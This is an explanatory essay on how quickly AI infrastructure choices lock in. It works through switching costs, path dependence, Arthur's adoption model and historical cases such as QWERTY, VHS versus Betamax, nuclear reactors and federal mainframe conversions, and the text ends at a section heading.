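# How quickly early AI infrastructure choices become locked in, and what reverses them

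## What lock-in means and how its speed can be measured

Lock-in occurs when users stay with a technology or supplier because switching would cost them more than they would gain from a better alternative. Economists began studying it in the 1980s, mostly through older technologies such as typewriter keyboards, railways and video recorders. It now matters for AI because companies and governments are choosing the chips, data centres, cloud services and models their AI systems will run on, and some of these choices will be hard to undo.

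An AI service rests on several layers, together called the AI stack. Chips and the data centres that house them form the bottom layer. The next layer is cloud services, the computing and storage that a provider rents out over the internet. Models run on these services, and a supplier usually offers them online for a fee per use. The top layer is the software that people work with. An imaginary hospital might keep its patient records with one cloud provider and use a language model to draft letters from doctors' notes. It could replace what it uses at any layer, but the work involved would differ greatly between layers.

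| Layer | What the hospital depends on | What it would have to change to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The cloud provider's processors, or servers of its own | Buy or rent other hardware, and adapt any software written for the old chips |
| Cloud services | Stored records, access rules, security logs | Copy the records out, rebuild the access rules, test security again, run two systems during the move |
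| Model | One supplier's model, with instructions tuned to it | Redirect requests, rewrite the instructions, check the new model's letters against real cases |
| Software | A drafting tool inside the records system | Install another tool, reconnect it to the records, retrain the doctors |

The layers also have to fit each other, which economists call technical interrelatedness. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains it with railways. Companies almost never replace track and wheels at the same time, so whichever they replace has to fit the other, and the track gauge outlasts every piece of equipment built for it. Similarly, a hospital that renews its cloud contract one year and its drafting tool the next has to make each renewal fit whatever is still in place.

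### The basic terms

A switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to move from one supplier or standard to another, including staff time and interrupted service. The installed base is the equipment, software and users already committed to a technology. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. For example, if most hospitals in a country use the same cloud, medical software makers have reason to write for that cloud first, and the next hospital has reason to join it.

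Switching costs and network effects can occur separately. A hospital with thousands of instructions written for one model faces a switching cost even if no other hospital uses that model.

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Path dependence concerns how users came to a technology, whereas lock-in concerns why they stay. Suppose the hospital picked its cloud because its head of IT had used the same one in a previous job. That outcome is path dependent, but whether the hospital is locked in depends on what leaving would cost it today and what it would gain by leaving.

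### Three durations

A statement that a technology "locked in within five years" can refer to three different lengths of time.

- **Time to dominance** runs from a technology's launch until one option has most of the market.
- **Time to costly exit** runs from a user's adoption until leaving would cost that user a substantial sum.
- **Exit time** runs from the decision to leave a supplier or standard until the last use of it ends.

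Market share, exit time and exit cost need not move together. One model could serve nearly every hospital in a country even if each hospital could switch to a competitor in a week. A hospital could also be unable to leave a supplier that never had more than a few per cent of the market. Leaving can also be slow but cheap, for instance if the hospital only has to wait for a contract to run out. A regulator who watches only market share will miss the hospital stuck with the small supplier, and may worry needlessly about the popular model.

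### Measuring the speed

Three measures can be used to compare lock-in across layers and technologies. The first is exit cost as a share of annual spending. If the hospital pays its cloud provider £1 million a year and leaving would cost £600,000, the share is 60%. This share needs to be compared with the savings from leaving. An alternative that saves 15% of annual spending would repay the exit cost in four years, before any interest. Whether the exit cost locks a hospital in therefore depends on how long it expects to use the alternative. Switching would save money over ten years, but not if the whole technology changes within three.

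The next measure is exit time, in months or years. It matters most when a user has a deadline, such as the end of a contract or a government order to stop using a supplier.

The last is the annual switching rate, *s*, the share of a supplier's customers who leave in a year. If *s* is constant, the share of today's customers who remain after *t* years is (1 − *s*)^*t*. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *t* gives the half-life, the time until half of them have gone:

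half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *s*)

For *s* = 10%, the calculation is 0.693 / 0.105, or about 6.6 years.

| Annual switching rate | Half-life |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 years |
| 5% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 1 year |

The formula treats all customers as equally likely to leave, which is rarely true. Suppose half of a supplier's customers switch at 20% a year and the other half never switch. The rate in the first year is again 10%, but after 6.6 years about 62% of the original customers remain, and the share never falls below half. A half-life calculated from one year's rate can therefore overstate how likely the remaining customers are to leave. The rate also misses customers who add a second supplier without dropping the first, known as multi-homing.

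A harder problem is that a low switching rate can mean customers are satisfied. Suppose two suppliers each serve 100 hospitals and lose ten in a year. At the first, only ten hospitals had a better offer, and all ten took it. At the second, 60 had a better offer, but 50 stayed because moving would have cost too much. The switching rate and half-life are identical, but only the second supplier has locked-in customers. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs to know how good the rejected offers were, how many customers tried to leave and gave up, or whether more customers left when leaving became cheaper.

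### The QWERTY dispute

Economists have argued over this ambiguity for decades, using the typewriter keyboard as a test case. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) asked why keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Christopher Latham Sholes had rearranged the letters on his typewriter so that the metal bars carrying the type would clash less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were already selling designs that had no type bars to jam, some with other keyboards. Yet the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer it too.

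On these dates, dominance took about 20 years from launch, and most of the change came in the last ten or fifteen.

David attributed the outcome to three conditions. First, keyboards and typists' skills had to match, which is technical interrelatedness again. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each additional machine made the skill more useful to typists, so the cost of using the system fell as it spread. Third, training was hard to reverse. Touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s, was taught from the start on Remington's layout. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

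Besides explaining how QWERTY became the standard, David called it the "wrong system". As evidence, he cited a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey developed in the 1930s. He wrote that, according to US Navy experiments from the 1940s, the Dvorak keyboard's greater efficiency would repay the cost of retraining typists within their first ten days back at full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, challenged the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is better than QWERTY and concluded that QWERTY is about as good a design as any alternative. In the Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. Liebowitz and Margolis retold the case for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

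The comparison was badly flawed. The report measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had picked the typists. Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies. A later researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

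Strong ran his own test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then continued training on Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill took extra training on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the switch would never pay for itself. Two smaller studies in the 1970s found similar retraining times. After about 100 hours, one group of typists was 2.6% faster than before and another had reached 97.6% of its old speed. Strong's study also had faults, which Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge, according to *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001), a largely sympathetic review of their work. But it compared the two options an employer actually had, and the Navy study is too weak to count against it.

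Lewin also notes that they claim only that no scientifically acceptable evidence shows a real advantage for Dvorak, not that QWERTY is the best imaginable keyboard or that Dvorak is worse.

Liebowitz and Margolis's account of how QWERTY won is less well supported. They showed that typists on other machines won speed contests in the late 1880s, which undercuts a popular story that one contest in Cincinnati decided the outcome. But David's explanation rested on typing instruction, and Puffert points out that they never answered it. They argued that makers of rival keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that makers did so in the years when QWERTY took over.

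In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) describe QWERTY as a near-optimal solution for the original machine. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would make neighbouring type bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. This evidence suggests that Sholes chose well, and David had never denied that Sholes was trying to prevent jams. The evidence does less to explain why the layout remained after typewriters with a different mechanism took over around 1900.

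Computers then removed almost all of the hardware cost, since a user can reassign the keys in software, yet few people have changed to Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak has little to offer, but it would also be expected if the cost had always been in retraining. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the gains from switching and the costs of retraining. Puffert seems right that, on this evidence, QWERTY is somewhat less efficient than the alternatives (by about 10%, on an estimate he cites from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman), but the claim that switching would cost more than it gained still stands.

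### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis concluded from the dispute that economists had treated evidence that history matters as evidence that markets make mistakes. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they therefore divided path dependence into three degrees.

First-degree path dependence means only that an earlier choice affects later options. Our hospital may have picked one of two equally good clouds on a whim and still be using it ten years later, with no loss to anyone. In second-degree path dependence, the choice was sensible given the information available at the time but turned out badly, and may later be regretted. The hospital bought the best model on the market, a competitor's model overtook it, and switching now would cost more than the hospital would gain.

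Third-degree path dependence requires a loss that people could have avoided or could still repair, because a better option was known and achievable when they made the choice, or is now. For example, a group of hospitals might all gain by moving to a common record format, even after paying every cost of the move, but stay put because none wants to go first.

In their scheme, only third-degree lock-in is a market failure, and they doubted that it occurs often. Anyone who knows of a better technology can profit from that knowledge, and the technology's owner can subsidise early users and recover the money once it has spread. Third-degree lock-in can last only if somebody has the information to choose correctly but can't make money from it. They read David's paper as a third-degree claim because he accepted the ten-day payback and blamed "decentralized decision making" for keeping the industry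 on QWERTY. Puffert thinks this reading relies too heavily on part of one sentence.

### David's reply and the burden of proof

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objected that the third degree rules out the problem by definition. If everyone would be better off after paying all the costs of moving, including the cost of reaching agreement, rational people would already have moved. He and Brian Arthur, the economist who modelled how an early lead can grow into dominance, had instead called a system locked in when it had settled into a stable arrangement that it could not leave without an outside shock. The arrangement may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody wishes they had avoided.

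His more practical objection is that a test of only whether leaving pays today takes the present switching cost as given, when some of that cost might have been avoidable at the start. The hospital can be right to stay with its cloud provider in year eight even though a different contract in year one would have made leaving cheap. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the hospital in year eight has nothing to fix. David would still count the avoidable part of the exit cost as a loss, which an early decision by a buyer or regulator can affect.

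The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) set out two requirements for a claim of path dependence. There must have been several workable paths, each stable enough that users would not soon have drifted back to a single outcome, and people must have chosen among them without giving much weight to the consequences that matter now. A claim of market failure also requires that the feedback that made the paths stable prevented prices from steering people to the best one. David argued that where network effects or learned habits are strong, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market chose well, so the burden of proof falls on those who think it did. He added that testing today's keyboards is not enough, since it leaves out decades of manual typewriters and whatever people spent on working around the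 layout's defects.

Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) replied in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* that David and others were exempting their theories from the need for empirical support while still claiming significance for policy. David has the stronger theoretical argument. But a public body that wants to pay for a change or force one needs an estimate of the gain, which it cannot get from doubt about the market's choice alone.

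Britain's small coal wagons come closer than QWERTY to meeting that standard. Puffert cites the historian Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone. Replacement was therefore unprofitable for the railways, although it would have benefited the country. It came only after the state nationalised the railways and mines following the Second World War. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier, so even here the case for third-degree path dependence is incomplete.

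## How early adoption decides between competing technologies

David explained QWERTY's success by feedback between typists and machines. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled this kind of feedback mathematically. Alfred Marshall had already written in the 19th century that a market where a firm's costs fall as it grows would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but economists could not tell which firm that would be. Arthur approached the problem by following adopters one at a time. A journal published the model in 1989, after six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper.

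### Arthur's model

Suppose hospitals are choosing between two new cloud services, A and B. Each hospital chooses when its old equipment wears out, picks whichever service is worth more to it that day, and keeps it for good. Half the hospitals are R-types, which prefer A (perhaps it works better with their scanners), and half are S-types, which prefer B. They choose in random order, so the next one is equally likely to be either type.

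What a service is worth to a hospital has two parts: a fixed value, and a gain for every hospital that already uses it. The gain might come from medical software written for that cloud, or from faults that earlier users have found and the provider has fixed. With made-up numbers:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type hospital | 50 + 0.5 × number using A | 45 + 0.5 × number using B |
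| S-type hospital | 45 + 0.5 × number using A | 50 + 0.5 × number using B |

At first, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. But suppose a run of R-types puts A ahead. An S-type gives up 5 by choosing A, and gets back 0.5 for each hospital by which A leads. At a lead of 10 the two services are worth the same to it, and beyond that it prefers A. The general rule is:

critical lead = value of a user's own preference / gain per earlier adopter

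Once A's lead passes this point, both types of customer choose A, so the lead grows with every arrival. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead. Arthur calls these two boundaries absorbing barriers because the process never returns after reaching one.

In the model, the worse technology can win even though nobody makes a mistake. Suppose all users are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier user who chose it, and B is worth 8 plus 3 for each earlier user who chose it. The first user picks A. A is then worth 11 to the second user and B is still worth 8, so the second user also picks A, and so does everyone afterwards. If the first two users had chosen B, it would have been worth more than A to every later user.

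Early adoption decides the winner only if the gains from adoption keep rising. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out, so its growth makes the alternatives more attractive. Arthur expects technologies like this to share the market. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains level off before either has won.

### The number of adoptions

Until one side reaches the critical lead, each adoption moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so the lead follows a random walk. Let *d* be A's lead, which is negative when B is ahead. The next adoption changes *d*² to either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)², and the average of these is *d*² + 1. So *d*² grows by an average of 1 per adoption. If either side wins at a lead of 10 (assuming that a hospital with no preference joins the leader), *d*² equals 100 at the end, and the contest therefore takes 100 adoptions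 on average.

Doubling the feedback from 0.5 to 1 per earlier adopter halves the critical lead from 10 to 5, which reduces the average wait to 5², or 25 adoptions.

Individual contests vary a lot around these averages. With a critical lead of 10, half are over by the 76th adoption, but about one in nine is still undecided after 200. The odds can also be uneven. If R-types abandon A only when B leads by 15, while S-types abandon B when A leads by 5, A wins three times out of four, and contests last 75 adoptions on average.

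Market share is a poor guide to when the contest ends. If A reaches a lead of 10 at the 100th adoption, it has already won with only 55% of users, but it needs another 350 adoptions to reach 90%. A technology can therefore take several times longer to become dominant than the outcome took to be decided.

The cost of reversing the outcome rises throughout that time. At the moment A wins, a very small payment would persuade the next S-type to stay with B. After 100 more adoptions, A leads by 110, and the payment would have to exceed 0.5 × 110 − 5 = 50, ten times the value of the S-type's original preference. Arthur concludes that small taxes or subsidies stop working once a technology has locked in.

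### From adoptions to years

Converting this count to calendar time requires an adoption rate. The table compares a steady market with one that doubles every year, assuming adoptions are spread evenly within each year.

| Adoptions per year | Time to 100 adoptions | Time to 25 adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 every year | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 in the first year, doubling each year | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
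| 100 every year | 1 year | 3 months |

Rapid growth shortens the time available to influence the outcome and makes the strength of the feedback less important. Making the feedback twice as strong cuts the wait to a quarter in the steady market, but only to about half in the doubling market, because most adoptions there come in the last year or two.

Large buyers shorten the contest further. In Arthur's model, all adopters are the same size, but a health ministry that orders for ten hospitals at once could give one technology the critical lead with a single contract.

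### What the model leaves out

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Adopters can't switch, so users' unhappiness never reduces a technology's lead. Nobody owns the technologies, so no one can cut the losing technology's price or pay people to adopt it. Adopters also can't wait, and they ignore what later adopters will do. In a real market, buyers who expect one technology to win may adopt it before it has much of a lead, and Arthur thought such expectations would probably make the market even more likely to tip.

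The model also leaves out improvements that don't depend on adoption, such as a breakthrough that makes B better regardless of how many people use it. In the hospital example, suppose B improves by 5 for everybody when A leads by 15. S-types now prefer B by 10 before counting users, so A needs a lead of 20 to win them over, and its lead of 15 is no longer enough. S-types go back to choosing B, and either technology could win again.

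Arthur acknowledged that the most common case in practice fits none of his models. People adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, they and their other equipment have adapted to it. He gave the programming language FORTRAN as an example. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is second-degree path dependence, and it can happen without a chance event at the start.

### Light-water reactors

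The best-known attempt to apply the model to a large industrial technology concerns nuclear power. A reactor needs a coolant and usually a material that slows neutrons. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, while the main alternatives used heavy water or a combination of gas and graphite. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Britain opened a gas-cooled power station at Calder Hall in 1956, and the United States opened a light-water one at Shippingport the following year.

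Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early for submarines and developed it heavily. This gave light water a head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a light-water plant from General Electric at a fixed price, and other American utilities ordered dozens more over the next few years. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Today more than four-fifths of the world's operating power reactors are light-water reactors.

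The United States took about seven years after Calder Hall to settle on a reactor design, and France took 13. Experience with light water helped settle the choice, as the model predicts, but so did government money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that research by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran nuclear power policy, accounted for about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors averaged around 40% of the agency's research, which implies roughly 4 to 8% of all federal research spending.

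Congress also protected reactor operators against large accident claims. The Department of Energy estimates that this protection was worth at least as much up to 2005 as the agency's research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, although it considers the figure highly uncertain. Public money alone does not explain why light-water reactors won, because the agency also paid for research on other designs.

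The Navy's role fits Arthur's model only loosely, because a single large buyer with a military purpose is very different from a random sequence of small buyers. But Arthur defined "small events" as whatever lies outside the observer's model, and a model of electricity costs would certainly not include a submarine's requirements.

It is harder to establish that the wrong reactor won. Cowan writes that experts consider light-water reactors inferior, and according to Nuclear Engineering International they were not the obvious choice. But no rival design got the same amount of development and use, so nobody knows what one would have cost after equal experience. Early national choices also persisted after light water had won worldwide: Canada kept its heavy-water reactors, and Britain went on building gas-cooled ones into the 1980s.

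### VHS and Betamax

Much better data exist for the contest between the home video formats Betamax and VHS. Sony launched Betamax in Japan in spring 1975, and JVC, a smaller competitor, launched VHS in October 1976. Cassettes made for one format did not work in the other's machines. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) compiles yearly production figures for both formats.

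| Year | Betamax made (thousands) | VHS made (thousands) | VHS share of the year's output | Lead in total made so far (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% | Betamax by 20 |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% | Betamax by 85 |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% | Betamax by 170 |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% | VHS by 114 |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% | VHS by 2,033 |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% | VHS by 11,191 |
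| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% | VHS by 37,686 |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96% | VHS by 103,723 |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% | VHS by 187,434 |

Betamax was 170,000 machines ahead of VHS at the end of 1977 and still lost. A year later VHS was ahead by only 114,000, and it never fell behind again. These figures don't fit the simplest version of Arthur's model, in which the size of the lead decides the outcome. Something other than the number of machines in people's homes must have favoured VHS.

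Cusumano and colleagues attribute VHS's victory over Betamax to the alliances that manufacturers formed between mid-1974 and 1977. Sony had begun preparing its factories before it asked other companies to adopt Betamax, so it had little room to change the design for them. It also refused to build machines for others to sell under their own names, and turned away Hitachi, which wanted a licence in 1975. JVC supplied machines to its partners and let them help develop VHS. By the end of 1976 it had the support of Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its parent company, the electronics giant Matsushita.

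Playing time mattered as well. The first Betamax could record for one hour, and the American television maker RCA thought customers needed at least two. In February 1977 RCA asked for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem, doubled VHS playing time to four hours within two months, and by the end of March had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines that year. Four other American brands then joined the VHS side, expecting RCA's format to win. By 1978 the VHS manufacturers could make 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax group.

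The choice therefore stayed open for about two years after Betamax went on sale. Manufacturers and distributors made most of the decisions that settled it. By the end of 1977, the companies had made only about 1.1 million machines in the two formats, less than 0.5% of the number they would make by 1988.

Video shops stocked more VHS films, which led people to buy VHS machines, which led shops to stock still more VHS films. This cycle is a popular explanation for why VHS beat Betamax, but it happened mainly in the 1980s, and VHS already had 60% of production in 1978. As late as 1983, 40% of owners never used pre-recorded tapes. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run without the rental boom, although Betamax might have survived as a second format. Betamax sales kept growing until 1984, even as its share fell every year. According to an NYU Stern teaching case,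 Sony, Betamax's maker, began making VHS recorders in 1988.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, Park (2004) estimated how much network effects contributed to VHS's sales advantage over Betamax in the United States from 1981 to 1988. In each year, VHS's network advantage explained at least 70 to 87% of its sales relative to Betamax, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the early 1980s, this network advantage came mainly from the expectation that VHS would grow faster. These results support Arthur's view of how a leader pulls away, but add a role for expectations, which he left out. They can't explain how VHS got ahead, because the data begin three years after it did.

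In *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004), Park simulated what would have happened if Sony had acted differently and found no installed base beyond which the outcome became irreversible. Sony could have turned the market around with a large enough advantage, but the size it needed depended on the gap in installed bases and on consumers' expectations. That gap was about 2 million machines worldwide at the end of 1980 and nearly 38 million at the end of 1984. A company that can spend money on its format can therefore cross Arthur's barriers, but the cost of doing so rises quickly.

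Cusumano and colleagues conclude that neither VHS nor Betamax had more than a temporary advantage in features, price or picture quality, though Betamax may have had a slightly better picture. So VHS's success is not a clear case of a worse technology winning.

### How often one design wins

Famous cases of a market tipping don't show how often this happens. *The emergence of dominant designs* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2006) examines a broader sample of 63 office products and consumer durables to determine whether a single design came to dominate each market and, if so, how long it took.

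They used a split-population hazard model. An ordinary hazard model estimates the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it has not happened yet, and usually assumes that it will happen eventually. A split-population model also estimates the share of cases in which it never will. If *p* is the probability that a product ever gets a dominant design, and *W*(*t*) is the share of those products still waiting for one after *t* years, then:

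share without a dominant design after *t* years = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *W*(*t*)

Suppose that 60% of products eventually get a dominant design, and that half of these get one within ten years. After ten years, 70% of all products still lack one: 30% will get one later, and 40% never will. An ordinary model would treat the whole 70% as contests that are slow to settle.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that some features affect whether a dominant design appears, some affect how soon, and two affect both.

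| Feature of the product | Dominant design more likely | Dominant design sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors find it hard to keep the profits for themselves | Yes | Yes |
| The product is a less radical innovation | Yes | Yes |
| Network effects are weak | Yes | |
| Companies spend heavily on research and development | Yes | |
| Many companies make, sell or supply things for it | | Yes |
| The market sets the standard, without a formal body | | Yes |

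The first feature fits the history of VHS. JVC shared its technology widely, and 40 companies were selling VHS machines by 1983–84, compared with 12 selling Betamax. According to the NYU Stern case, this openness also kept JVC from earning much on its investment.

The result for network effects is more surprising, since in Arthur's model stronger feedback makes a market tip sooner. One possible explanation is that buyers facing an expensive mistake wait for a winner, which Arthur's adopters can't do. If enough buyers wait, no winner emerges. Strong network effects also make winning more valuable, so companies have more reason to keep an incompatible product going and to spend money defending it.

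Another explanation is that many network effects are local. A hospital may care which cloud other hospitals in its country use, but not which cloud hospitals abroad use. Suppose that ten countries each run Arthur's contest between two clouds with even odds. Strong feedback would settle each contest quickly, but the chance that the same cloud wins all ten is only 1 in 512. Users in each country could be locked in even though the world has no dominant design. These explanations are compatible, and a correlation across 63 products can't distinguish between them.

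Strong network effects do not reliably protect the first company to enter a market. *First In, First Out* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) examined 45 office products and consumer durables and found that strong network effects shortened pioneers' survival overall, although the result varied with how radical and technologically intensive the product was. Sony's experience with Betamax fits this pattern.

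### Why famous cases mislead

Keyboards, reactors and video recorders are poor evidence of how often technologies lock in, because people study them for having locked in. Suppose 30 of 100 contests end in lock-in, and historians write about 20 of those 30 but only five of the other 70. Lock-in will then appear in 80% of the cases they write about, when the true rate is 30%.

The cases also tend to be ones where somebody thinks the wrong technology won. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if they had received the same development. He dated petrol's decisive gain in North America to 1896 to 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. He cited a 1970 NASA study, which estimated that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But nobody had mass-produced the car in that estimate,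 and Arthur warned against relying on engineering claims of this kind.

Tellis, Yin and Niraj write that researchers have long disagreed about whether the best products usually win high-tech markets or network effects let worse ones dominate. Each side can find examples, so more hand-picked cases won't settle the question.

Selection also distorts estimates of speed. In the earlier example with a critical lead of 10, the average contest takes 100 adoptions. Counting only the contests that finish within 200 adoptions leaves out the slowest ones and lowers the measured average to 78.

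*Appendix A* of History of Computer Communications lists several faster contests from the 1980s. Local area networks, which connect computers within a building, competed with the data PBX, an older kind of switching equipment. The networks' share of the two products' combined revenue rose from 58% in 1982 to 91% in 1986. Among types of local network, the appendix shows Ethernet holding about 59% of the market from 1986 to 1988, while IBM's late entrant, token ring, grew from 4.5% to 15.5%, mostly by taking share from smaller designs. An observer in 1988 could have classed this as a win for Ethernet, a success for a newcomer or a contest still in progress, and each choice would have led to a different estimate of how fast such markets settle on a winner.

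The sample of 63 products is better than a list of famous cases because it includes products that never developed a dominant design. But it covers office equipment and household goods, which people mostly buy one at a time and replace after a few years. Its results may not carry over to power stations, data centres or cloud contracts, where fewer buyers make much larger purchases.

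## How switching costs build up inside an organisation

Real organisations can switch systems, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model of competing technologies, but the cost of switching usually rises the longer they use a system. Much of the increase comes from their own work, such as writing programs that run only on one supplier's machines.

### The parts of a switching cost

Our hospital would have to pay £600,000 to leave its cloud provider. The table divides this sum into six parts, using made-up amounts.

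| Part | Cost | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software | £300,000 | Grows with every program written for the old provider |
| Running two systems in parallel | £120,000 | Grows with the size of the system and the length of the move |
| Retraining staff | £60,000 | Grows with the number of users |
| Moving data | £50,000 | Grows with the amount stored |
| Security approval | £40,000 | Mostly fixed: one approval per move, however heavily the hospital uses the system |
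| Contract penalty | £30,000 | Fixed by the contract, and usually smaller near its end |

A delay in one part of the switch can raise the cost of another. The hospital has to keep the old system running until the new one works, so if rewriting takes six months longer than planned, the hospital also pays to run both systems for six more months.

Suppose that leaving would cost the hospital £300,000 from the first day, excluding rewriting, and that its programmers add £100,000 of future rewriting each year. The total is then £400,000 after one year, £500,000 after two and £600,000 after three, but none of it appears in the hospital's accounts until it tries to leave.

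### When switching pays

An organisation should switch when the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Present value is what a series of future payments is worth today, given that money received later is worth less. For a gain of *G* a year over *n* years, at an interest rate *r*:

present value = *G* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

Suppose a competitor would save the hospital £200,000 a year for three years, after which the hospital expects to replace the whole system. At 10% interest, those savings are worth £182,000, £165,000 and £150,000 today, or about £497,000 in total. Switching would cost £600,000, so the hospital should stay with its current supplier.

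Halving the cost of rewriting would reverse the decision, because the total would fall to £450,000 and the hospital would be £47,000 better off switching. Cheaper rewriting, perhaps with AI-written migration code, could therefore make switching worthwhile for some users even if every other cost stayed the same.

By the same rule, the hospital becomes locked in just before the end of the second year, when the £100,000 of rewriting added each year takes the cost of leaving past £497,000. If the programmers wrote more portable software and added only £50,000 of rewriting a year, the hospital could still gain by leaving until almost the end of the fourth year.

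Rapid technical progress makes alternatives better, but it also makes them obsolete sooner.

| Annual gain from switching | Years before the next replacement | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | 4 | £634,000 |
| £200,000 | 3 | £497,000 |
| £300,000 | 2 | £521,000 |
| £400,000 | 1 | £364,000 |

The hospital would recover a switching cost of £600,000 only by moving to the slowest-changing alternative. In a fast-moving market, it could see a better offer every year and be right to refuse each one. Switching could make sense if some of the work carried over to later moves. Software rewritten in a portable form would still be useful after the hospital left the new supplier, so the gain would outlast that supplier's advantage.

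The rule applies only when the organisation can choose whether to switch. If the government orders it to switch, as in the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI model Claude, it still incurs the switching costs.

### What conversions cost federal agencies

Some of the most detailed figures on switching costs come from the US government's mainframes, the large central computers it used for payments and records. In the 1970s, a program written for one manufacturer's mainframe usually needed changes before it could run on another's. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1980), the government's auditor, examined six purchases in which agencies had changed manufacturer. It compared the conversion costs the agencies had considered when choosing a supplier with the actual costs, or the likely costs where work was still under way.

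| Part | Considered by agencies ($ million) | Actual or expected cost ($ million) | Share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting software | 2.1 | 24.1 | 43% |
| Running two systems | 0.1 | 20.0 | 36% |
| Preparing the site and installing equipment | 2.5 | 6.7 | 12% |
| Training | 1.2 | 5.4 | 10% |
| Total (before rounding) | 6.0 | 56.2 | 100% |

The agencies had considered about a ninth of the cost. The largest omission in percentage terms was the cost of running two systems, which the agencies had considered in only one of the six purchases. These shares do not apply directly to an AI contract, because the auditors did not list data transfer, security approval or contract penalties separately, and a cloud customer today would have little site work to pay for.

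The Department of Energy's research centre in Richland, Washington, underestimated its software costs by a factor of nine. Its contractor took 18 of about 1,000 programs, counted the lines that programmers had to rewrite by hand, and scaled up the result to estimate a total of $366,000. By 1979 the expected cost was $3.4 million. The auditors thought the 18 programs were simpler and better documented than the rest. They believed the centre would have kept its old supplier if the estimate had been accurate.

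The Veterans Administration moved 260 programs that handled benefit payments from an IBM computer to a Honeywell. It expected the work to take 12 months, but the work took at least 26. Many converted programs ran too slowly, so programmers had to rewrite them. New laws also required changes to the old programs during the conversion, and staff then had to repeat those changes in the converted versions.

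The software work and parallel running cost the VA nearly $8.5 million. The VA was already designing a new system, due in April 1983, that would replace the converted programs about three years after the move. Keeping the old computer until then would have cost $5.9 million. Even an accurate cost estimate would have been misleading unless the VA had also considered how briefly it would use the converted programs.

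In all six purchases in the sample, the agency changed manufacturer. The sample does not include agencies that stayed because conversion looked too expensive, and their conversion costs may have been higher.

### How programming habits change the cost

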